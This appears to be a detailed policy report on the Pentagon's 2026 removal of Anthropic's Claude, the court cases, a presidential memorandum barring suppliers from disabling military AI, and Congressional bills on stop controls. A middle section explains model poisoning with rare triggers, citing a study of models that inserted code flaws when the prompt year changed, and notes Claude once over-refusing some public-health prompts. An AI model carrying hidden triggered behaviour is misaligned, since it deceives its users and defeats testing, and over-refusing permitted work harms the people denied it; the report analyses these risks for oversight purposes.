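
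Trump's order came the next day. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to ban those dealings. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

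### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin's court in San Francisco heard one challenge, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Blocked the president's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation for the time being |
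| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Found the first designation and most agencies' bans unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond. She also found that the Pentagon had not followed its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. Two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat in his memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Whatever Michael's motives were, an official who is bargaining with a supplier is badly placed to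 judge whether its product is safe to leave running.

The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same two judges formed the majority in September, finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit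 Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

Critics think this reading of the law is too broad. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's words describe different threats. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

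None of these rulings required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Even Lin's March order left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means, so the removal could continue whichever side was winning in court.

### How a model gets onto a classified network

Most customers send their prompts over the internet to servers that the AI company runs or rents. The company can replace the model overnight, block a request or close an account. A classified network has no such connection to the company, so the model has to run inside the network.

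Lin describes the process, relying mostly on sworn statements by Anthropic executives. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security. They also give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with set baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests. Once officials approve the model, it runs on the cloud provider's servers, and users reach it through programs such as Maven. Its weights then stay fixed. Anthropic cannot patch them, so an update means training a new model, which has to go through the same tests.

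Anthropic also can't see what users ask. Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but the scores stay with the government and the program cannot block anything. No technical measure therefore enforced the two contractual limits. If an analyst had used Claude to plan surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody told the company.

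In a March filing, the government warned that Anthropic might "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during operations, according to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. Michael's memo also raised the possibility of hidden back doors. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the military used its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*.

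Anthropic's executives have an obvious interest in saying this. But the Pentagon and its contractors, who control the network and were best placed to produce evidence of a hidden connection, produced none. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to the deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

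The table sets out which fears the arrangement supports.

| What the supplier might do | Could Anthropic do it on a classified network? |
|---|---|
| Shut down the running model | No |
| Change the running model | No; it can only offer a new one for testing |
| Watch how the military uses it | No |
| Deliver a new model with a hidden flaw | Possibly, if the tests miss it |
| Train a model to refuse certain requests | Yes, but users would probably notice |
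| Stop supplying new models | Yes, though the old one could keep running |

Companies other than Anthropic hold the kill switch in this arrangement. The cloud provider could presumably stop the servers, and the contractor whose program relays prompts to the model could stop relaying them. An official worried about a supplier's power over an operation should look at those companies at least as closely as at Anthropic.

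Michael's memo also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A model with fixed weights does not change in this way, though its answers can become outdated. To fix that, the Pentagon would have to accept a newer model from the supplier it distrusted.

### Behaviour trained in before delivery

By the summer, the government's main argument was "model poisoning", the risk that Anthropic would train harmful behaviour into a future version before handing it over. This is a more serious worry than the remote switch because nobody can find such behaviour by reading the model's files.

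An incident in 2025 showed that a model's training can limit its users even when no one intends harm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals are easy to notice, but an analyst might never notice that a summary had left out one important report.

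Testing a model with 3,000 typical prompts would probably reveal a harmful answer that comes up once in 1,000 prompts. If the answer appears only when a prompt contains a phrase found in one in a million prompts, the same test would have a 0.3% chance of revealing it. A saboteur would choose a rare trigger like this, such as the name of a port that matters only in wartime.

A language model can be trained to behave harmfully only under certain conditions. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic staff trained experimental models that wrote sound code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

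Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a planted flaw. This lack of evidence was a good reason to rule against the government, which had to justify its actions, but it doesn't prove that the tests would catch a careful saboteur. The government also weakened its case by conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI, Google or xAI could poison a model in the same way. Replacing Anthropic reduces the danger only if the new supplier is more trustworthy, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with an operation.

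The Pentagon could reduce the risk of sabotage without deciding whom to trust. Testers could run pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as the date or the country, and look for unexplained differences in the answers. They could also compare how models from two suppliers answer the same question, since the suppliers are unlikely to have planted the same flaw. Neither method would find every trigger, but both would make sabotage harder. The second becomes practical once several models run on the same network.

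### Seven months to withdraw a model

The Pentagon withdrew Claude gradually instead of suspending it, and Maven was still using it when the war began. Anthropic pointed out in court that this contradicted officials' stated fear that the supplier might sabotage an operation. The six-month withdrawal is weak evidence that the fear was insincere, because a force may keep using a system it distrusts when being without it would be worse, as the Patriot crews of 2003 showed. According to Scientific American, Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, so no tested replacement was ready. Michael's friendly email of 4 March is stronger evidence of insincerity.

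Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Those offices could presumably wait for a new tool without endangering anyone. They had also built less around Claude than the intelligence staff who used it every day.

Most of the work of replacing Claude lies outside the model. Staff have to disconnect and rebuild each integration (each place where another program sends Claude a question or uses its answer). As in a rollback, data formats and prompts that worked with one model may not work with the other. The replacement also has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes there can be "excruciating", and that even installing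 Microsoft Office takes many months.

Users also have to learn a new set of mistakes. Kahn expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias early on, since people would keep checking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones. In a hypothetical example, Claude makes five errors in every 100 summaries, and experienced users catch four of them. The new model makes four, but in unfamiliar places, and the same users catch one. Three errors get through instead of one, even though the new model is more accurate. Units could limit this risk by running both models on the same documents for a few weeks and studying where they disagree, but only if they start well before the deadline.

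Claude's limited role made all this less dangerous. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than to an independent agent. It did not control any weapons, so a faulty replacement could mislead an analyst but not fire a weapon.

In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that "about 90%" had moved off Anthropic, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), but he didn't specify whether he meant systems, users or work. He also said that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the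 end of the month.

The Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline of 1 September by about five weeks. The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Korean report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) puts the delay at around two months, which does not fit these dates, and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) complains that nobody explained the delay. The order in which the work finished supports the Korean explanation. Maven is a single large program with one main supplier, Palantir, which could concentrate on it, while the last tenth probably consisted of many smaller systems with different owners.

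Most accounts of how well the replacements work come from people with a stake in them. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. An official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

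Some uses of Anthropic's technology continued after the order. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers in the San Francisco case said the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon security system. The lawyers added that the Pentagon could forbid the second use by other means. Lin's order also cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Code that contractors wrote with Claude remains in their products after they stop using the model, and the trade associations that supported Anthropic in court described a "compliance crisis" over what to do about it.

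Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, because any supplier might fall behind. That reason would apply even without a dispute. A second model is a useful fallback only if officials have already approved it and staff already use it for part of their work. Keeping one ready costs more in licences, testing and training, but it would have let the Pentagon suspend Claude on 27 February if it had truly believed the danger was immediate.

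### Is a usage limit a way of controlling operations?

The government argued that a supplier that restricts how the military may use its product has taken some control over operations, even without a switch. Michael's memo called Anthropic's terms an "operational veto". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive, talking to a contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

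This argument has some merit. A contract can stop an operation without any technical means if officers obey it. A military lawyer who thinks a planned use would break the terms may well advise against it, even if the supplier knows nothing about it. Voters can hold a president, but not a company, responsible for military decisions. The June 2026 memorandum on suppliers largely supports the government's position.

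Anthropic answered that it had never tried to decide how the military fought. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the one its executive had asked about. The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for about two years, given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised the product. It was also free to buy from another supplier, and eventually did.

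The limit on autonomous weapons is easier to defend than the limit on surveillance. It was mostly a judgement about reliability, like a manufacturer's load limit on a crane. Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's competitors, told the court that current AI cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon could have tested that claim and disproved it if it was wrong. The limit on surveillance was partly a judgement about what a government should be allowed to do, which is normally a matter for Congress. Amodei replied, in effect, that Congress had not caught up with the technology.

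The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. If so, the limits would have had little practical effect, and it objected mainly on principle. But OpenAI, which agreed to replace Anthropic on the classified networks, soon added restrictions on surveillance after a public backlash, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon seems to have accepted some limits from a supplier it preferred.

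The government's strongest argument is that a commander facing an incoming missile has no time to telephone a company for permission. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide. Claude was not connected to any weapon in 2026, so the problem was hypothetical, but it would be real for a model that helped to run air defences. A better contract would list the exceptions in advance and let a commander act first in an emergency and inform the company afterwards.

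## The order that suppliers may not switch systems off

On 5 June 2026, while Anthropic's lawsuits were still before the courts, President Trump signed a memorandum that turned the Pentagon's complaint about an "operational veto" into a general rule. It requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that their people depend on for missions, unless the federal government knows and approves.

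The rule takes the switch away from suppliers without specifying who in the government should hold it.

### What the rule covers

The White House text applies to agencies, so it does not bind a supplier until an official writes it into a contract. It also gives nobody a right to sue. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, is waiting to see "what that looks like in a clause", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

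Whoever drafts that clause will have to decide whether "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies only to "materially modify", the words just before it, or also to disabling and degrading a system. If it applies only to modifying, no company may have any means of disabling a system, even on the government's instructions, and the military could hardly rent AI from a cloud provider. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies "without prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying. That reading makes more sense because it lets a supplier disable a system when officials ask it to.

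The rule requires that a company be unable to switch a system off, which is stricter than forbidding it to do so. A cloud provider that promises never to stop its servers can still stop them. Yet agencies may comply "through contractual clauses or other means", so a promise may be enough. A promise would probably restrain an American company that wants more government work, but not a hacker inside the company's network or a dismissed employee whose password still works. The rule can only be an aim against an enemy, who can already degrade a drone system by jamming the drone's link.

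The phrase "prevent use of" could have the broadest scope. Breaking Defense says the memorandum orders an end to contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses the company's AI, although the memorandum's text never mentions usage restrictions. A contractual ban on autonomous weapons gives the supplier no technical power over a model on a classified network, but officials could argue that it prevents a use. They could argue the same about a model trained to refuse certain requests. Commercial models generally refuse some requests, so most of them would break the rule on that reading.

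In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, drafted a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that suppliers build safety mechanisms into a model during training and can't easily remove them afterwards. The June version dropped this ban and a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Pentagon's lawyers will face the same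 objection if they treat a refusal as a way of preventing use.

### Ending a supplier's contracts

As far as the law allows, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. A single emergency shutdown seems unlikely to count as a repeated pattern, though an individual contract could let the government act after the first one. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revised GSA clause is less strict, since the government would have to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before terminating for cause.

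A sudden termination could itself deprive troops of a system they depend on. Agency heads may therefore grant waivers of up to a year, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence on threats. They must report each waiver themselves, in writing, to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The Pentagon's removal of Claude took seven months, so a year would have been enough. Breaking Defense suggests that the National Security Agency could continue to use Anthropic's Mythos model under such a waiver.

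The memorandum does not make clear whether a waiver can be renewed. If not, an agency that depends on one supplier should start testing a replacement on the day it receives the waiver. Testing would be much less urgent if the agency could renew.

### Deadlines and missing documents

Besides the update to the autonomy directive and the classified annex, the memorandum called for a policy by 3 September on using AI in "national security systems", a term that covers the government's military, intelligence and classified networks. It also set a deadline of 3 October for faster buying procedures, a strategy on AI risk with basic security practices, and standard test methods.

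The policy on national security systems matters most for shutdown, because it has to contain "implementation and reporting requirements". The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems are responsible for writing it. The president was reorganising the committee, an interagency body, that same month through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that this second memorandum also confirms that the director of the National Security Agency can issue emergency directives for these systems across the government. Such a directive might halt a compromised model everywhere at once, but it is a cybersecurity power and may not cover a model that makes mistakes without any attacker.

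As of early December, none of these documents seems to be public. Some may exist, since the annex is classified and the White House reviews the security practices and test methods before publication. Officials may also have sent suppliers new contract terms privately. Outsiders can't yet tell what a supplier must do to comply, or whom it should call when something goes wrong.

### What it replaced

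The memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024, and its "associated guidance". The most important guidance was the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that could seriously endanger safety, rights or national security. Weapons came under the Pentagon's autonomy directive instead.

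Civilian agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, which the Trump administration's budget director issued in April 2025. The table compares the three.

| Situation | 2024 framework (rescinded) | M-25-21 (outside national security systems) | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fails its tests before use | Agency should not use it | Agency must plan how to reduce the risks, and an official must accept what remains | Agency must test, by methods still to come |
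| A danger appears in use | Reduce it "as appropriate" | Have a plan to discontinue use; stop if proper mitigation is impossible | Be able to take "corrective action as needed" |
| Agency has not followed the safety practices | It may not use high-impact AI without a waiver | It must "safely discontinue" the AI function | No published rule |
| Waivers | From safety practices, for a year, renewable; yearly public count | From safety practices, certified each year; public summary | For keeping a supplier, for up to a year; report to two presidential assistants |

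The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum contains nothing to replace the framework. This is true of the published text, but the framework was weaker on stopping systems than one might expect, because it never expressly ordered anyone to switch off a running system. It gave agencies 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to assess and test any high-impact AI they wanted to keep using. If a fault appeared after a system had passed, the framework required monitoring and mitigation.

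Its rule on estimating civilian casualties came closest. Agencies could not use AI to make these estimates before a strike unless the system was rigorously tested throughout its life and trained staff supervised it. If engineers changed such a tool and nobody retested it, planners would have had to stop relying on it. The new memorandum has no equivalent rule.

M-25-21 contains the clearest duty to stop, but military networks are exempt from it. A military hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients on an ordinary network must stop using it if the hospital can't properly reduce the risks, whereas the June memorandum places no such duty on a command post with a dangerous targeting tool. The memorandum does require the overdue policy on national security systems to be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". That policy could therefore include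 the same duty.

They would have to adapt it for systems such as missile batteries, which can be more dangerous off than on. One version would require units to stop using a system with a serious uncorrected fault unless a named commander records that stopping would be more dangerous. The commander would have to renew that decision every day.

Defenders reply that the memorandum takes safety seriously in other ways, and OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* points to its emphasis on incident response. But none of the memorandum's published orders uses that term, and the memorandum's definition of it omits containment, in which responders isolate or shut down the affected system before repairing it. The long-standing guide to computer incidents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, includes that step. The requirement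 that AI be "controllable" would allow containment but does not make it mandatory.

### What compliance would take

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the government must be able to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and keep working if its relationship with the supplier fails. This list is better than the memorandum's because it begins with the government's own power to stop a system. Each item needs its own contract terms.

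| Contract term | What can happen without it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A working copy on machines the government controls | The supplier or its cloud provider cuts off access | The government needs chips and staff to run it |
| No remote changes to the approved version | The model's behaviour changes during an operation | The version ages |
| The right to keep and run earlier versions | No rollback is possible | Old security holes return |
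| A licence that continues during a dispute | The software locks itself, or using it becomes unlawful | The supplier will probably charge more |
| Stop controls in government hands | Officers have to ask the supplier to stop | Somebody has to be on duty |

The government's copy of the model is likely to be the hardest term to negotiate. A model's weights are often the supplier's most valuable property, and a spy could steal any extra copy. A compromise is escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the files and releases them if the supplier withdraws. Escrow protects the supplier better but takes longer to work, since engineers may need days to install a model they have never run. The contract should also specify what the government receives. The National Law Review notes that it is often unclear who owns weights that a company has retrained for the military, and that the standard defence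 clauses on data and software were not designed for AI.

A copy is of little use without enough computers to run it. Suppose normal service takes 50 servers and the military keeps ten in reserve. It could then handle only a fifth of the usual requests. Commanders need to decide beforehand which users come first.

Having several suppliers also helps. According to the fact sheet, eight companies had agreed by May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If two suppliers act independently, the chance of losing both is 0.04%. But if both models run on one company's cloud, and that company has a 1% chance of withdrawing, the chance of losing both is just over 1%. Adding a second cloud would then reduce the risk far more than adding a third model.

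The rule on modifications is hard to apply to security patches. Requiring a separate signature for each patch may leave a network exposed for days after attackers learn of a flaw, but letting suppliers install patches whenever they like means they can still modify the system, which the rule forbids.

The government could instead approve certain patches in advance. The contract would list which patches qualify, such as those that replace a faulty component in the software around the model without changing the weights. The supplier would send each patch to a government computer, which would check its signature, run a fixed set of tests and install it only if the results matched. Officials would receive a notice at once and could reverse the change. Anything that altered the model's answers would still need a person's approval. This seems to satisfy both "knowledge" and "approval", even in the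 fact sheet's stricter wording.

### A dangerous fault at two in the morning

Suppose a supplier runs a tool for the Army that checks proposed artillery targets for nearby friendly troops. At two in the morning in Washington, one of the supplier's engineers finds that last week's update makes the tool miss some friendly units. It is already daytime where soldiers are using the tool. The supplier could switch it off in a minute, but the contract forbids this without approval, and the official who can give it is asleep.

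Comparing the error rates makes the case for letting the company act less obvious. In this invented example, two targets an hour have friendly troops nearby.

| Choice | Share of friendly units missed | Missed warnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty version on | 1 in 10 | 0.2 |
| Switch the tool off; officers check maps by hand | 1 in 5 | 0.4 |
| Return to the previous version | 1 in 100 | 0.02 |

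Switching the tool off would double the danger. The engineer knows how often the faulty version misses warnings, but probably not how often officers would miss them without the tool, which depends on how well they work without it and whether they are under attack. This is a good reason to leave the decision to the military. But if nobody decides until eight o'clock, the faulty version will miss 1.2 warnings on average. An officer who answered the telephone and ordered a rollback within 15 minutes would cut that to about 0.2.

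The rule is reasonable only if the government can respond to a supplier's warning at any hour. Each contract should name a desk that is always staffed, with an officer who can suspend the tool or roll it back without waiting for the official who authorised it. The memorandum allows suppliers to give warnings but does not require them to. The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction requires suppliers to report critical vulnerabilities, but a company's lawyers might argue that failing to detect a platoon is a performance problem instead. They might also want to study the contract before anyone admits to a fault. A clause protecting suppliers that give warnings in good faith would reduce that delay.

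The contract could also let the supplier restore the previous approved version after 20 minutes of unanswered calls, but never switch the tool off. The government would approve this arrangement in advance. An intruder in the supplier's network could misuse this power to bring back an old security hole, so the contract should require two employees to confirm the change and an immediate alert to users. On a classified network like the one that ran Claude, the supplier has no connection to the model, so it could not restore the earlier version and would have to keep calling.

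### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Large suppliers will sometimes cut off services to a military customer for reasons other than a fault, as Microsoft did in 2025. In August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, 50 days after the report, the company disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used. It based the decision on its own business records because it does not look at what customers store. It continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

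This was a slow and incomplete way to stop harm. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Copying that much takes about a week at 100 gigabits a second, so a customer given only an hour's notice would have lost access to most of it. An Israeli official told reporters that the decision would not harm operations. Officials have every reason to say so, but the claim is plausible if the unit had already moved its data.

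A supplier that did the same to an American unit would break the June memorandum's rule. It could decline to renew its contract or challenge the practice in public, but it could not end the service on its own. Supporters of the rule can fairly point out that Microsoft acted on a newspaper investigation, and that the next company might act on a mistaken one in the middle of a battle. But as far as anyone outside knows, no superior of the unit Microsoft acted against had stopped the practice. The memorandum bans unlawful surveillance but leaves enforcement to commanders and agency heads, who may have ordered the surveillance themselves.

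The rule also doesn't restrict the government's own power to stop a model. On 12 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to an analysis in Lawfare. A copy installed on a classified network could have kept running during those 19 days, but a unit that used the models through Anthropic's servers might have lost access. Officials should therefore check which military users depend on a model before issuing such an order.

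The order worked because Anthropic could withdraw its models. If the Pentagon takes that ability away from its suppliers, officials will no longer be able to stop a military system by instructing the company, and they will need working controls of their own.

### The argument over the rule

Most experts who have commented accept the rule's aim. In Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment, Nguyen defends the rule as a way to manage dependence on technology that the government "cannot easily walk away from". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts the memorandum among several signs of caution because it guards against undetected flaws and contractors "with their own agendas". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum rightly stresses testing and controllability and is not a dramatic break with Biden's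 policy.

The doubts are mostly about who will apply the order. Horowitz supports making commanders accountable, but questions whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy on responsible AI. He also asks what the United States gains by giving up a leading company's talent and technology. The harm could grow if the termination rule leads other companies to avoid defence work, or to stay and keep quiet about faults.

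The rule makes sense for a supplier that would switch off a system during an operation for commercial or political reasons, but it removes one possible check on military AI without requiring another. While Memorandum 25 was in force, agencies at least had written conditions for using high-impact AI. They may still follow internal rules based on those conditions, since the memorandum requires agencies to update their policies only after the new guidance appears, but a later official could drop those rules without public notice.

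Nguyen argues that Congress should put the memorandum's main elements into law and should itself set the limits on surveillance. A statute could add the duty to stop that the memorandum lacks, and a president could not cancel it by signing another memorandum.

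## Shutdown requirements in bills before Congress

In June 2026, senators included a requirement for built-in stop controls in their draft of the 2027 defence act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy and authorises its spending. In July, two House members proposed a separate law that would let the government order AI companies to shut down dangerous models. Negotiators released a compromise defence bill on 8 December, but it is unclear how much of the Senate's language it keeps.

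### What the Senate committee wrote

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June and reported it five days later as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon or military AI system and to intervene in or terminate its operation. The system would have to include fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give its controllers enough monitoring data, and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

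Most of this comes from two bills by Democrats. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it as the basis for its own text. The Coons-Reed bill would put much of the Pentagon's directive into law, but it has no repository and no fail-safe clause. Both are in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. Kelly's six design requirements match the committee's almost item by item.

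The Coons-Reed bill improves on the directive's "governable" principle, which does not specify who should be able to shut a system down. The bill gives "human operators" the means to disengage or deactivate a system, and it covers "illegal" as well as unintended behaviour. An operator could therefore stop a weapon that works as designed but attacks something the laws of war protect.

The draft also bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The directive never defines that phrase. The Coons-Reed bill's definition only sorts weapons by the risk to life if they fail, which is little or none at Level 1 and moderate to high at Level 2. Coons and Reed's summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), describes this as matching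 oversight to risk, but the bill never specifies how much judgment each level requires. For AI tools that are not weapons, the tests for Level 2 are whether the tool uses protected personal data and whether its failure would severely affect the Pentagon's mission. Harm to civilians is not one of the tests, so a tool that put a school on a target list might stay in Level 1.

### "When appropriate given system design"

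Kelly's bill requires all six design features only "to the maximum extent practicable". The three that matter most for stopping a weapon (supervision, the ability to intervene and manual control) also apply only "when appropriate given system design".

The first qualifier leaves the duty in place, because an official who omits a stop control has to argue that including one was impracticable. The second can remove the duty altogether. Suppose an engineer saves weight by designing a loitering munition without a radio link, so that nobody can stop it after launch. Under the first qualifier, the Pentagon would have to show that a link was too heavy or too expensive. Under the second, it could reply that intervention is not appropriate for a munition designed without a link, and so avoid a rule meant to govern such design choices.

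Some exception is still necessary, because no command can usefully reach an interceptor a fraction of a second before impact. The fail-safe clause calls for manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". A Patriot crew beside its launcher could comply, but a drone pilot could not, because jamming deprives the pilot of manual control.

A narrower exception would cover both cases. Every weapon would have to accept a stop command unless the command could not arrive or take effect in time. For weapons exempted on those grounds, designers would have to set limits on time and area in advance, and a named official would have to approve the exception.

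The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee text mentions neither qualifier, so the committee may have dropped them. But the second qualifier also appears in Kelly's definition of "ultimate human responsibility". The committee adopted that phrase, and if it also adopted the definition unchanged, the loophole remains.

Kelly's bill sets stricter rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision. The Pentagon could not field one until its chief operational tester had certified it, and an independent team would first have to try jamming and deceiving it. The certificate would also have to cover retesting after "any significant software update". Retesting would catch a badly retrained model but could delay an urgent repair, since the bill does not define "significant".

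### Weapons the rules would miss

The exceptions in the Coons-Reed bill may be a larger gap than the qualifiers in Kelly's bill. Under the directive, an exempt weapon skips the senior review but must still meet the design rules. The Coons-Reed exceptions also remove the design rules, including the requirement to keep a means of deactivation. These exceptions cover operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, similar weapons that protect unmanned vehicles, and all unarmed platforms.

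Read literally, the bill would not require an off switch on a Patriot battery or an unarmed drone boat. Patriot would still have one in practice, because operators can by definition interrupt an operator-supervised weapon. The directive would also still apply, but the Pentagon could change it, and one purpose of a statute is to keep the rule in place if that happens.

Another exception covers weapons that nobody continuously monitors. In their summary, Coons and Reed promise a manual override until AI is about as reliable as crewed systems. The bill's test is stricter. The Secretary of Defense must find the weapon "safer and more reliable" than supervised alternatives. If errors are rare, testers might need thousands of realistic trials to show that a weapon meets this test, as they would for a flight termination system.

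The Secretary must also notify the congressional defence committees, any of which can block the exception by objecting within 30 days. However, a president could treat a committee's objection as advice, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law.

Approvals under the bill would expire after three years, while the directive sets no expiry date. A fielded weapon whose approval had lapsed would go through review as if it had never been deployed. The bill does not require units to stop using it in the meantime.

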